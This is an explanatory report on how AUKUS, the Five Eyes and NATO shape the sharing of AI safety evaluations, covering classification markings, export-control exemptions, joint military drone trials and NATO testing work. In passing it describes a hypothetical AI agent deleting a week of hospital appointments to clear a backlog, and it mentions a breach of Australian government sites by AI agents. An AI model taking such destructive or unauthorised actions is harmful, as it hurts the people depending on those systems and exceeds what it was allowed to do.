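# How military alliances shape the sharing of AI safety knowledge and evaluations

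## The kinds of AI safety knowledge and the rules on sharing it

AI safety knowledge covers how artificial intelligence can cause harm and how to prevent it. Much of it concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Few countries have a company that builds these models, so most governments learn about the risks from foreign developers, other governments or published research.

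Some of these governments are also military allies. NATO commits 32 countries in Europe and North America to each other's defence. AUKUS is a security pact between Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States, and its Pillar II covers advanced technologies other than nuclear submarines. The Five Eyes intelligence partnership consists of those three countries, Canada and New Zealand. Allies have long had rules on who may read which secrets. Officials wrote most of those rules for war plans and intercepted messages, but the rules can also cover the results of an AI test.

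Governments also share AI safety knowledge through civilian bodies. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which the British government founded in 2023, tests frontier models with the developers' consent. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that began as the US AI Safety Institute. Both belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network). UK AISI (2026) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

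### Tests, incidents and research

An evaluation, or test, is a structured check of what an AI system can do or how it behaves. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australian Department of Industry, 2025) describes a joint test by Network members of how well AI models follow safety rules in different languages. A model that refuses a dangerous request in English may comply in another language, and no single country has the speakers to test every language.

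The methods behind a test are knowledge too, and they can be more sensitive than the score. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) points to elicitation, which means drawing out the best performance a model is capable of. Telling a model to "think step by step", for example, made it much better at many tasks. Testers need such techniques to find out how dangerous a model could be in skilled hands, but developers can also use them to build stronger models.

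Incident data are records of an AI system causing harm or nearly causing it, including logs, causes and fixes. If an AI agent cleared a backlog in a hospital's booking system by deleting a week of appointments, the incident data would include the log of its commands, the explanation of the error and the repair. Public incident databases rely on news articles, as Bucknall and colleagues note, so they will tend to miss accidents that staff caught in time and never announced. Governments would need a common definition of an "AI incident" before they could usefully pool their records.

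The remaining kind is research on making AI systems behave as intended. A well-known product of this research is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model towards the answers they prefer. The technique makes models more useful as well as safer. This makes it harder for a government to decide whether to share such work, because a safety method can also help a competitor.

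Developers hold most of this knowledge, because they have the models, the usage logs and the results of their own tests. Civilian institutes hold what they learn when developers give them access. Defence ministries hold the results of tests on military systems, and seem to exchange them less than one might expect. CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, found in 2021 that testing and evaluation was an important but under-represented part of military cooperation on AI. Intelligence agencies know about foreign systems and attackers, and employ people who can judge whether a model's answer about a weapon is correct.

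Several parties can hold the same result. The American and British institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release in 2024, so OpenAI and both governments had an interest in what happened to the findings.

### What can stop a transfer

In a hypothetical but realistic case, a government institute doing pre-release testing finds that an AI model can discover and exploit flaws in the software that runs power stations. An allied government would like to read the report. Up to six obstacles can arise, and any one of them is enough to prevent sharing.

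The first limits on sharing come from the developer, which may have opened its model to the institute on the understanding that trade secrets stay private. Governments have markings for such material. American intelligence agencies use PROPIN, for proprietary information, and the British equivalent is COMMERCIAL. These labels can apply to documents that contain no state secrets. An institute that depends on developers' consent also has a practical reason to keep its word, since it will want access to the next model.

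Classified information is legally marked as secret and restricted to people who have a security clearance and need the information. Under the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), American officials mark information Confidential if a leak could damage national security, Secret if the damage could be serious and Top Secret if it could be exceptionally grave. They must be able to identify or describe the damage, and the information must fall into one of eight categories. One category includes weapons of mass destruction and another includes weaknesses of infrastructure, so the power-station result would easily qualify.

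The order covers only information that the US government owns, controls or produces, or that others produce for it. A developer's private test of its own model is not normally covered, but the same test done for CAISI can be. Officials may also classify a collection of individually harmless items if together they reveal something new. For example, they could classify a table of unremarkable test scores if the scores together revealed a weakness that no single score did. Classification usually lasts ten years and can be extended to 25.

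To read a classified document, a person needs an official finding of eligibility, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a "need-to-know", so a clearance alone is not enough. The British system, which the UK Government's *Government Security Classifications Policy Quick Read* summarises, has the tiers OFFICIAL, SECRET and TOP SECRET, and staff must balance need-to-know against "need-to-share". The American and British levels do not match exactly, because information at even the lowest American level is classified, while OFFICIAL covers most of what the British public sector produces.

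The next label is the releasability marking, which shows whether foreign governments may receive a document and, if so, which ones. NOFORN prohibits release to any foreign government. REL TO, followed by country codes, allows release to the listed countries. DISPLAY ONLY allows officials to show the document to a named country but not to leave a copy. This last option is a poor substitute for sharing AI tests, because foreign officials who see a score but cannot keep the questions cannot rerun the test.

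Under a 2011 manual, updated in 2012, from CAPCO, the office that then ran the marking system for US intelligence, a document can be shared as a whole only with countries cleared to receive every part of it. If one paragraph may go to Australia and Britain and the next only to Japan, no foreign country may receive both, so the whole document becomes NOFORN. When American staff draw on classified material that an ally sent without release instructions, and they have no other guidance, they add NOFORN by default. They then need approval to send the passage back, even to the ally that supplied the material. Rules like these can leave a report with many contributors open to very few readers, though the details may have changed since 2012.

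Originator control bars a recipient from passing information on without the originator's consent. The UK Government's *Protecting international RESTRICTED classified information* (2020), which covers a low grade of secrecy used by NATO and some countries, defines the originator as the government or international organisation that owns the information, even if a contractor wrote the document. A private testing firm that finds a dangerous flaw while working under a contract covered by these rules therefore cannot decide on its own to send its report to a second government as a warning.

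Under the rules in the CAPCO manual, if Britain and the United States jointly own a secret result, Australia can receive it only when both agree. Britain has had a similar rule for its own "eyes only" labels. Under Statewatch's *Government Security Classifications April 2014*, a document marked "UK / US EYES ONLY" may not go to any other foreign government without the originator's consent.

Export controls are laws that require a licence to send certain goods, software or technical data to foreigners, even when none of it is secret. The University of Northern Iowa's guide *Export Controls* includes spoken disclosure and visual inspection in its definition of "export". Disclosing controlled technical data to a foreign national inside the United States also counts, and is called a "deemed export", according to the University of Montana's guide. A British engineer working in Washington may therefore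 need a licence to hear controlled technical data from an American colleague.

Fundamental research, except on encryption software, is generally exempt from export controls, according to Missouri State University's *Export Control Definitions*. An academic paper on training models to behave well should therefore be free to cross borders, but notes on how an AI system performs inside a missile probably will not be. The State Department (2024) proposed exempting much AUKUS defence trade from licence requirements.

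The sixth obstacle is a political instruction to stop sharing. Under the 2009 order, American agencies may give classified information to foreign governments on several grounds, including the consent of the agency that produced it and "direction of the President". These grounds permit sharing but don't require it, and a president or minister who wants leverage in an unrelated dispute can tell officials to stop. They can do this without classifying anything, and there may be no marking on paper to show why the exchange ended.

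### Secret and merely controlled

A large amount of government information is neither public nor classified, though people often use "classified" for anything a government will not publish. The distinction matters a great deal for AI testing. The United States calls this material controlled unclassified information, which a law or policy requires agencies to protect. The Department of Defense's *Controlled Unclassified Information Markings* (2024) lists export-controlled data as one category. Reading controlled unclassified information requires a lawful government purpose but no clearance.

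Unclassified material can still be closed to every ally. Under the US National Archives' *CUI Registry*, agencies may put limits such as NOFORN, REL TO and DISPLAY ONLY on it, but they should encourage access and not use the limits unnecessarily. Under NATO guidance, documents marked NATO UNCLASSIFIED are, despite the name, for official use only and must go through a release procedure before outsiders can have them.

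In practice, controlled and secret files differ in the equipment and staff that a recipient needs. British SECRET material requires secure networks on dedicated physical infrastructure. A small civilian institute can receive a controlled file once someone approves the transfer, but it may have no lawful way to open a secret one.

### For and against secrecy

Some tests are dangerous to publish. To judge whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, testers need questions and correct answers about making biological weapons, and publishing those answers could itself help someone make one. Similarly, a study of what AI-assisted hackers could do to a national power grid requires detailed knowledge of the grid, which could also help attackers. Bucknall and colleagues add that a good test of a dangerous ability gives anyone trying to build that ability a way to measure progress.

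A separate argument for secrecy is that test questions can leak into the text developers use to train models, much of which comes from the internet. A later model can then score well because it was trained on the questions, and the test stops measuring anything useful. This is a strong reason to keep questions private but a much weaker reason to hide results. It hardly calls for state secrecy, since a well-guarded server would be enough. Early experiments suggest that testers can run evaluations in secure environments without revealing the test data to the other side.

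Bucknall and colleagues were also writing about rivals, with the United States and China as their main example. Allies have less reason to fear that a partner will use a shared test against them, but a partner could still let the test leak, and each additional recipient adds to that risk.

Secrecy can lead institutes and governments to repeat each other's mistakes. An institute that never hears of another's failed method is likely to try it again, and a government that never sees the log of an accident abroad may install the same system with the same fault. Secrecy also makes results hard to check. If one government tells another only that a model "passed", the second has to trust the first, because it cannot see which questions the testers asked, how hard they pushed the model or what they counted as a pass. Common methods would let countries interpret and build on each other's results,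 but countries cannot agree on methods that they may not describe to each other.

Secrecy also tends to spread beyond the material that needs it. *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*, Lauren Harper's September 2026 article for the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that most American classification decisions are subjective. For example, the State Department may approve a document for release, but the CIA may insist that it stay secret. The last usable count is from 2017, when officials made 58,501 original decisions to classify something and about 49 million derivative ones, or more than 800 for each original. In a derivative decision, staff reuse or summarise material that is already secret and carry the marking over. Harper is an advocate for openness, and her article concerns American secrecy in general, not AI. Still, derivative marking would work the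 same way on AI tests, so one cautious decision to classify an evaluation could lead to the same marking on every later report that uses its findings.

On paper, the 2009 order already guards against much of this. Officials may not classify information to hide errors or prevent embarrassment, and they should not classify it if they seriously doubt the need for secrecy. They also may not classify basic research that has no clear link to national security. When only a small part of a document is secret, they should put that part in a separate annex where practicable. An institute could use the annex rule to share the finding and the recommended fix with many countries and the attack code with only a few. The argument for secrecy is strongest for that code and for weapons questions and their answers, and weak for the record of an accident whose cause the developer has already repaired.

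### One result under three markings

Suppose CAISI discovered that the model in the earlier example can attack power-station software, and American officials classified the report as Secret. If they want to share it with allies, which members of the Network may read it depends on the alliance they share it through.

| Marking | Network members that may receive the report | Network members that may not |
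|---|---|---|
| AUKUS: REL TO USA, AUS, GBR | Australia, UK, US | Canada, EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea |
| Five Eyes: REL TO USA, FVEY | Australia, Canada, UK, US | EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea |
| NATO: REL TO USA, NATO | Canada, France, UK, US | Australia, EU, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea |

The Five Eyes consists of the AUKUS countries plus Canada and New Zealand, though New Zealand is not in the Network. Unlike the Five Eyes, NATO includes France but not Australia. NATO is by far the largest of the groups, yet it includes no more Network members than the Five Eyes does.

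Of the European Union's 27 member states, 23 belong to NATO, but the Union itself does not. Most member governments could therefore read the report, but the Union's AI officials in Brussels could not, and originator control would stop the governments from passing it to them. Japan and South Korea are treaty allies of the United States, but they could not read the report under any of the three markings. The same is true of Kenya and Singapore, which could not read it either.

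Alliance labels are attractive partly because the lists of countries already exist, but officials can also name countries individually. The Department of Defense guide contains the sample marking "REL TO USA, EST, ISR, FVEY, NATO", which names Estonia and Israel alongside two existing groups. Officials could add Japan and South Korea to the power-station report in the same way, provided that each passed the usual foreign disclosure procedure.

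A country's place on the list also doesn't guarantee that the right people there see the report. The marking permits release to the country, but the copy may go to a defence ministry whose staff never show it to the civilian institute.

Judging what an alliance contributes requires examining particular exchanges and refusals, not just its membership. The same four questions apply to each case: what one side shared with the other, through what channel, what the holder withheld and why, and whether the alliance made a difference. The last is the hardest to answer because allies also share knowledge through civilian institutes, companies and published papers. An alliance made a difference only if the knowledge would otherwise have arrived later, in less detail or not at all.

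## AUKUS Pillar II: joint AI trials by three allies

Australia, Britain and the United States announced AUKUS in September 2021. Pillar II is the part that does not concern nuclear submarines. *Impact and effort* (2026), a policy brief from the United States Studies Centre in Sydney, lists eight Pillar II workstreams. Six are technological, including AI and autonomy, and the other two are innovation and information sharing.

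David Nockels, who leads Pillar II in Australia, told companies in the Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS (Advanced Capabilities) Webinar* in mid-2026 that the program aims to get new equipment to the armed forces quickly. Any safety knowledge the partners share is therefore a by-product of building sensors, drones and weapons that work together.

An AI and Autonomy Working Group coordinates the AI work, largely through field trials. Government scientists bring drones, software and data to a military exercise, connect them and see what works. The best-known series is Resilient and Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Technologies (RAAIT). The UK government's *AUKUS takes another step forward with real-time AI trials* lists participants in one 2024 trial, including Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), its Australian counterpart, seven American defence bodies and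 contractors such as Deloitte. The British and American AI safety institutes are not on the list, although both existed by then.

### Five trials, 2023 to 2026

Dstl organised the first trial on 28 April 2023 at Upavon, an airfield in Wiltshire. AI-equipped drones from the three countries worked as a swarm to find and follow military targets. This kind of AI is much narrower than a chatbot. A typical detection model takes in camera images and marks the areas it classifies as a tank or a truck.

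According to the US Department of Defense's *AUKUS Partners Demonstrate Advanced Capabilities Trial*, the partners exchanged AI models at Upavon and retrained them in flight. Retraining means adjusting a model with new examples. A model that learned from pictures of vehicles in open fields may miss the same vehicles under trees, and retraining it on pictures that show them there can correct this. The Pentagon also said the countries shared the data behind their models. The Australian Department of Defence (2023) linked the trial to the goal of "robust and trustworthy AI", but neither government published how accurate the models were before or after retraining.

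The next trial took place in 2024 at Project Convergence, an exercise that the US Army hosts. Inside Unmanned Systems' *AUKUS Tests Autonomous, AI-enabled Sensing Systems* describes how a British RedKite drone detected opposing forces, adjusting as it collected data, and a second drone took detailed pictures to confirm this. The information went to an operations centre, where a uniformed "AI officer" checked it before triggering a simulated strike by an Australian XT-8 drone. A joint team retrained the AI and loaded it onto the aircraft. The allies shared sensor data, models, control of the drones and some of the testing. The ten-hour claim below is about that testing.

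The British government called this the first use of AI sensing in a real-time military environment, although the Pentagon had described the Upavon trial in much the same terms a year earlier. Nearly all the public evidence on these trials comes from their organisers, who have an interest in announcing firsts.

The Australian Department of Defence describes several experiments that the partners ran in July 2025 during Talisman Sabre, an exercise in Australia. They put jointly developed algorithms on an Australian P-8A patrol aircraft for the first time. The algorithms analysed signals from the three countries' sonobuoys, floating devices that listen for submarines. The department reports that the algorithms can locate submarines faster than human operators. The partners also used AI on air, land and sea vehicles to disrupt a mock amphibious landing, and exchanged both models and sensor data.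 Japan joined a separate experiment that used sound to send orders to an underwater drone.

Later in 2025 more than 200 military staff, scientists and company employees met on Australia's east coast for Maritime Big Play, a series of exercises on operating uncrewed vessels together. In the October 2024 round, operators in Australia and the United States had each controlled vehicles off the other country's coast. The 2025 round tested about 30 new systems, and an Australian underwater drone, Speartooth, carried equipment from across the partnership. Nockels said that the partners worked with companies during the exercise to address "capability vulnerabilities". No other public account comes closer to describing shared failure data, but he did not say what the vulnerabilities were or which of them involved AI.

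The most recent of the five trials was the British Army's Warfighting Experiment on Salisbury Plain in March 2026. The partners flew drones and exchanged mission and sensor data in near real time through a shared command hub. The Australian account does not mention any exchange of models, test results or assurance methods (procedures for showing that a system is fit to use).

### The ten-hour claim

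After the Project Convergence trial, Kimberly Sablon, the Pentagon's principal director for trusted AI and autonomy, made the most specific public claim about joint testing. She called it a "huge milestone" to be able to collect data, train AI systems, test and evaluate them, and adapt to unexpected threats in "less than 10-hours at the edge". "At the edge" means on or near the equipment in the field rather than in a distant data centre.

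If the claim is right, it matters for safety because retraining can make old test results unreliable. A model that learns to find tanks under trees may also start mistaking tractors for tanks. Forces that retrain models in the field therefore need to retest them there.

Sharing gives the partners more combinations to test. Sablon said that each country used to build its own models from its own data for its own platforms, but the partners can now mix datasets, models and platforms freely. If each country brought one dataset, one model and one type of drone, there would be 27 possible combinations, and only three would come entirely from one country. An American test of an American model on an American drone is weak evidence of how the same model will behave on an Australian drone after retraining on British data. A joint ten-hour cycle suggests that the partners had at least a working method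 for checking such combinations.

However, Sablon did not say how much of the ten hours was spent on testing. She also did not say whether the figure described one good run or a typical one, what the passing score was, who set it, or whether any model failed. The second and third countries may have rerun the tests or simply taken the first country's word.

Quick tests also have a statistical limit. If a model makes no errors in *n* independent tests, a tester can be 95% confident only that its true error rate is below about 3/*n*. Supporting a claim of fewer than one error in 1,000 therefore takes roughly 3,000 tests without an error. A computer can run 3,000 recorded images through a model in minutes, but this reveals little about how the model handles images unlike those, and it doesn't test how several drones, a jammed radio and a tired operator behave together. Testing that requires flights,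 and few flights fit into ten hours. A cycle this short could probably catch a badly broken model, but it could not show that serious failures are rare enough.

### The export licence exemption

The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) normally require a US State Department licence or other approval to send a military AI model from the United States for use in an ally's drone. In 2024 the department proposed exempting much AUKUS trade from this requirement, and its rule *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2024) made the exemption law from 1 September that year. The department published the final version, *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2025), on 30 December 2025.

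The early trials came before the exemption, so they must have relied on licences, government-to-government agreements or other exemptions. The partners exchanged models at Upavon more than a year before the exemption existed, and Britain announced the Project Convergence results three weeks before it took effect. The 2024 rule changed the paperwork for later work, especially for companies.

Under the exemption, eligible parties may send each other military goods, software, technical data and services without a licence. There are five conditions:

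1. The activity must be to or within the territory of Australia, Britain or the United States.
2. Everyone involved must be eligible. This covers American companies and individuals registered with the State Department, national government departments and agencies of all three countries, and "Authorized Users".
3. The item must not be on the Excluded Technology List.
4. The value must stay below the level at which Congress has to receive notice, and the deal must not involve making major military equipment abroad.
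5. The sender must include the standard notice that US export law applies, which, as DLA Piper (2026) explains, must reach the end user and everyone who handles the shipment.

Authorized Users are mostly British and Australian companies, universities and other bodies. They sign compliance terms, their own government reviews them, and the State Department then lists them. The two countries had more than 700 by December 2025. Nockels put the Australian number at about 620 in mid-2026 and said Australian users had filed nearly 2,500 notices of transfers to Britain and the United States.

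The 2025 rule also made British and Australian national government bodies eligible without needing a place on the list. AISI therefore appears to qualify, as does CAISI on the American side. If so, export law would not stop an American defence laboratory from sending AISI its tests of a drone's AI, though the rule does not require the laboratory to send them.

The Excluded Technology List contains many kinds of missile technology, cluster munitions, the F-22 fighter, nuclear weapons items, much submarine technology, and some classified equipment for intelligence gathering and encryption. The State Department checked three months of licence requests for Australia and Britain and found that the list would still have blocked about 18% of them from using the exemption. The department processed those requests in 16.6 days on average, which is tolerable for a planned project but would be a long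 wait for a warning about a dangerous fault.

The 2025 rule left the list unchanged. Nockels called it a continuing barrier, and Australian officials have been lobbying Congress to use the 2027 defence bill to loosen the treatment of missile technology.

### AI models and test data under the exemption

The Excluded Technology List does not mention artificial intelligence. Whether an AI model or test result can be transferred without a licence depends on the equipment it belongs to.

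The exemption covers technical data as well as hardware. The eCFR's *Technical data*, an online text of the federal regulation, defines this to include information required for the design, operation, repair, modification or "testing" of military items. The rest of the definition, which CustomsMobile reproduces, adds software directly related to military items and excludes information in the public domain. A detection model made for a military drone would normally count as such software, and the instructions for testing it as technical data. Test results are less clear-cut, but they should count when engineers need them to operate or improve the system.

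Two changes in 2024 helped AI work in particular. The State Department's first draft had excluded certain source code, the human-readable text of a program. The department deleted that exclusion after five commenters objected, some because engineers need source code to develop systems and connect them. It also removed drone flight-control systems from the missile exclusion.

The exclusions also cover "directly related" technical data, so a test report can need a licence because of the weapon it concerns. The examples below are illustrative and assume that both sides are eligible and meet the other conditions.

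| What one partner wants to send another | Do the arms export rules apply? | Does it need a licence? |
|---|---|---|
| Detection software for a small military drone | Yes | No |
| Instructions for testing that software | Yes | No |
| Results from testing AI in a ballistic missile's guidance system | Yes | Yes |
| A published paper on how to test military AI | No | No |
| A company's safety tests of a general-purpose chatbot | Usually not | Not under these rules, though commercial export controls may apply |

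The exemption does little to help governments share knowledge about frontier models, because arms export rules never covered most of what governments want to know about them. The main obstacles are company confidentiality, classification and political decisions.

Under the exemption, eligible parties may send classified items without an export licence, but they must still follow each country's security rules, and neither ally may see a report that American officials have marked NOFORN. One commenter asked the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to review their classification policy so that staff would not routinely add markings that keep military items from Australia and Britain. The US Department of State replied that this was outside the scope of the rule. That is fair as a legal answer, but it leaves routine over-marking in place, which is a harder obstacle to remove than the licence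 requirement.

The exemption also applies only within the three countries, apart from a 2025 addition for support to their forces on deployment. Britain would need American authorisation to pass the same technical data to Japan, even though Japan worked with the partners at Talisman Sabre. The US Department of State rejected a commenter's proposal for a general licence that would have allowed material for AUKUS projects to be passed on to allies such as NATO and Five Eyes members. Canada has its own older exemption, but it covers only unclassified items.

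### Assessments after five years

Outside analysts in 2026 mostly asked whether Pillar II was producing usable equipment. In August 2025, Charles Edel and Abraham Denmark, who was the Pentagon's senior AUKUS adviser at the time of the Upavon trial, had already called its technology priorities "too broad and unfocused", according to The Strategist's *If AUKUS Pillar Two isn't focused*. A year later, Edel (2026) wrote in *AUKUS Turns Five*, for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, that the pact had built a framework for deterrence and now had to prove that it worked.

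*Making AUKUS Pillar 2 deliver* (2026), a December brief by Bryce Barros for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, argues that successful experiments are not enough to get equipment to soldiers. Barros would judge Pillar II by how well systems perform against agreed requirements and how long they take to reach first use. The first measure would benefit safety knowledge, because the three countries would have to agree on a test before they could agree that a system had met a requirement. The second could hinder it, because cutting testing is an easy way to save time. The benefit would depend largely on whether the requirements included reliability and safe failure or only range, speed and accuracy.

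The Centre for Statecraft & National Security's *AUKUS Renewed* (2026), by Sophia Gaston, traces a "culture of caution and secrecy" to the clandestine negotiations that produced AUKUS, and argues that limited transparency has weakened public support for the pact. The paper is about AUKUS as a whole, not AI tests, but such a culture would discourage the allies from disclosing test results at least as much as submarine plans, since a poor result is embarrassing as well as sensitive.

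Nockels rejects the charge that Pillar II has achieved nothing, and says that much of the work is classified. He may well be right, but outsiders cannot check. None of these assessments measures whether the partners' AI has become safer, and the United States Studies Centre's three recommendations for the AI workstream concern drone numbers, targeting networks and logistics. The closest thing to a safety proposal is an AI "test and evaluation sandpit", which the Business Council of Australia's *Australia's AUKUS Pillar II opportunity* suggests as one of three starter projects. A standing test site would be more useful for comparing results than a series of separate exercises, if the partners kept the tests the same each year.

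### The UK–US partnership of September 2026

On 22 September 2026 Britain announced the start of work on a separate AI and autonomy partnership with the United States. *Prime Minister drives global work on artificial intelligence at UNGA* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists the two participating bodies as the Ministry of Defence's Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. They are to speed up "trusted, interoperable capabilities" and help Britain protect infrastructure such as sea lanes and airspace. The announcement presents the partnership as building on AUKUS, but it does not include Australia.

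The word "trusted" could mean a serious programme of shared testing or very little. Business Quarter's *UK-US AI partnership targets critical infrastructure* (2026) noted that the government had published no detailed timetable, budget or list of projects. The announcement also does not mention exchanging evaluations or incident reports. So far it shows that the two defence ministries want to work more closely on AI, but not that either has given the other any safety knowledge as a result.

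### Frontier models, failures and incidents

No published Pillar II output appears to concern frontier models. The AI in the public accounts finds vehicles, analyses underwater sound or helps to run drones. The governments have published no incident data or accounts of failures, such as a false target, a lost drone or a model that got worse after retraining. Armies hold trials in large part to find faults, and with about 30 new systems at one exercise, some things surely went wrong. The partners presumably told each other about them.

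The three countries could be secretly testing how large language models behave in a military headquarters, and the public record would not show it. A large programme of this kind would probably need the AI companies or the civilian institutes, and the published list of participants includes neither. This is only weak evidence against such a programme, because the list covers a single trial in 2024.

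AUKUS probably helped the three allies exchange military models and sensor data. Governments do not normally give targeting software to countries they don't trust with their defence, and the trials gave engineers a reason and a place to combine their systems. It is hard to say how much the pact added, because the three were close intelligence and military partners long before 2021. There is no public sign that it has affected exchanges about commercial AI. The breach of Australian government sites by OpenAI's agents, for example, involved a company's product and civilian victims, and the partners have not published any Pillar II procedure for reporting such an event.

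## NATO: common AI principles and testing methods

NATO officials working on AI mostly write principles, methods and research reports for the alliance's 32 members to apply at home, whereas engineers from the three AUKUS countries load models onto each other's drones. NATO members decide by consensus, so a common rule on AI needs every government's agreement.

### Six principles for military AI

NATO defence ministers endorsed the alliance's first AI strategy in October 2021. In the summary that NATO published, the members and the organisation itself commit to six Principles of Responsible Use. These cover all the AI that they develop or consider deploying:

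- Lawfulness: uses of AI comply with national and international law, including humanitarian and human rights law where it applies.
- Responsibility and accountability: people use AI with judgement and care, and a human is clearly responsible for it.
- Explainability and traceability: people can understand and review an application, including its sources and procedures.
- Reliability: each application has well-defined uses, and testers check its safety, security and robustness in those uses throughout its life.
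- Governability: people can detect unintended consequences and switch off a system that misbehaves.
- Bias mitigation: developers take active steps to minimise unintended bias in applications and data.

Reliability is the principle most directly related to testing. A model that finds trucks well in satellite images needs a new test before an army uses it on a low-flying drone. However, certification may follow "NATO and/or national" procedures, so a government can comply by testing a system domestically without sharing the result.

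### Testing in the 2024 strategy

NATO leaders endorsed a revised AI strategy at their Washington summit in July 2024, partly in response to generative AI. Breaking Defense's *NATO updates AI strategy for the age of ChatGPT* (2024) describes the strategy's passages on testing as much more detailed and directive than the brief suggestions in the 2021 version.

The main addition is a plan for alliance-wide "Testing, Evaluation, Verification & Validation". Verification checks that a system meets its specification, and validation checks that it suits its purpose. For example, an army might order software that must find 95% of the vehicles in a set of aerial photographs. Software that finds 96% passes verification, but it may still fail validation if every photograph shows a summer field and the army expects to fight in snow.

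NATO intends to use test centres affiliated with the Defence Innovation Accelerator for the North Atlantic (DIANA), its agency for supporting start-ups and other innovators. According to NATO's *Innovation and technology adoption* (2026), DIANA expanded its network from 90 test centres to 182 in March 2024. DIANA supports many technologies besides AI, so probably only some of the centres can test AI. But a small country with no suitable laboratory could benefit a lot from using one in another member country.

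In the revised strategy, NATO acknowledges that it needs to know more about the available testers, certifiers and "public and private AI safety bodies". That description would cover AISI and CAISI, but the published summary contains no arrangement for obtaining their results. It also does not require the test centres to send their findings to other members. NATO offers to be a "platform" for exchanging information and good practice, and members decide what to contribute.

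### The review board and its certification standard

NATO established the Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board in October 2022 to turn the six principles into practical tools. According to NATO's *Summary of the establishment of the Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board* (2022), each member nominates one person, who may come from government, academia, a company or civil society. The board writes toolkits, guides their use inside NATO and gives members a forum to exchange views. Its published mandate includes no power to inspect a member's AI systems. The board must avoid creating "unnecessary barriers" to the rapid adoption of AI.

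One of the board's main tasks was to write a certification standard for responsible AI. Work started on 7 February 2023. According to Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Starts Work on Artificial Intelligence Certification Standard* (2023), the board was due to finish by the end of that year.

NATO seems to have missed the deadline for its certification standard. *Responsible AI and data exploitation at NATO*, a staff briefing from May 2024 (Nguyen, 2024), lists the alliance's policy milestones but no finished standard. NATO's timeline records the start of the work but no completion by the July 2024 summit. The revised strategy refers more loosely to a "growing range" of standards, assessment templates and other tools. NATO does not appear to have announced a finished certification standard since then, and its November 2026 description of the board does not mention one.

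The standard would have done little to spread test results even if the board had finished it on time, because the board planned a process standard, which covers how a team works rather than how well its product performs. An assessor might confirm that the developers documented their training data, assessed the risks and named a responsible officer, but another country would still not know how often the system mistakes an ambulance for an armoured vehicle.

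The board's work also binds NATO's own bodies more tightly than it binds governments:

| | NATO's own bodies | Member governments |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the six principles | Committed | Committed |
| Assess projects against the principles | Project leaders do so periodically | Optional |
| Meet the certification standard, once issued | Required | Optional |
| Report AI failures to all allies | No published duty | No published duty |

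Nikos Loutas, NATO's head of data and AI policy, said in the Philippine News Agency's *NATO's AI strategy focuses on responsible use* that the board helps allies exchange information. That information may well include accounts of failures, but members would share them voluntarily.

NATO's cyber defence rules require secure incident reporting, so they would probably cover an attack on AI running on a NATO network. They would not obviously cover a model that made a serious mistake without being attacked. Operators may also struggle to distinguish foreign interference from a system failure, as Kunertova (2026) warns in *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, a study by the Atlantic Council with NATO's Office of the Chief Scientist. If two countries' drones lost their targets in the same week, each country might blame a local fault. By comparing logs, they might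 discover that someone had tampered with data that both had used for training.

### Research by national laboratories

The Science and Technology Organization (STO) is NATO's best-developed route for sharing AI research. It brings together more than 6,000 active scientists and depends heavily on laboratories, universities and companies in the member countries. In its science strategy, NATO (2025) describes the members as the "bedrock" of its knowledge base, which is shaped by their policy and funding decisions.

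Researchers who want to join the NATO Science and Technology Organization's joint research programme contact a national coordinator, according to *CPoW 2024*, the organization's guide to the programme. They can start with an exploratory team, which may develop into a research task group lasting about three years. This lets governments cooperate on one problem without giving each other access to the rest of their laboratories.

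The task group closest to frontier AI is SAS-SCI-207, which runs from January 2025 to January 2028. According to the Belgian Royal Military Academy's *NATO STO RTG SAS-SCI-207*, the group is evaluating language models for military use and developing a repeatable way to compare them. If it succeeds, a Belgian and a Canadian laboratory could test the same model and see whether their scores agreed. Disagreement could reveal that one laboratory's questions were too easy or that its staff had not got the model to perform at its best. But the timetable is slow, and by 2028 the members will be using models several generations newer than those available when the group began.

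Another group, HFM-330, spent four years on meaningful human control, which roughly means that people understand and direct an AI system well enough to be responsible for what it does. The STO released the group's report on 14 January 2026, according to GovConExec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems* (2026). A conference paper that builds on the group's work, *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, lists safety, legality and system performance among the reasons for keeping people involved. This kind of research is easy to share because it can help designers without exposing any particular weapon's weaknesses.

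Two exploratory teams have worked on AI assurance and AI security. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, helped lead this work and maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. DefenseScoop reported that the security team was adapting real attacks on industry and government systems to the ways NATO uses AI. The team met often online and at least twice a year in person. MITRE's Christina Liaghati said that countries and organisations needed to share as much data as they could. MITRE also called for exchanges of protected threat intelligence and vulnerability data, which suggests that members were not yet sharing enough of it.

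These groups have produced methods, reports and examples of attacks, but no public STO output appears to give scores for a named AI system that several members tested together.

### What members keep outside NATO

NATO has its own classification levels, which from lowest to highest are NATO RESTRICTED, NATO CONFIDENTIAL, NATO SECRET and COSMIC TOP SECRET. They apply to information that NATO produces or that a member submits to it. Under a 1997 agreement on information security, members must protect this information according to its level and get the originator's consent before disclosing it outside the alliance.

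A national document enters this system only if its government submits it. If a targeting system failed a French army test, the report would carry a French marking. NATO could not order France to hand it over, even if a majority of the other members voted for it.

NATO's size also gives governments a reason not to share information. A document that circulates throughout the alliance can reach 32 governments, so a member that distrusts even one of them may withhold a sensitive result from all of them. It can still share the result directly with a few close allies. This is probably one reason the three AUKUS countries test AI together even though two of them already belong to NATO.

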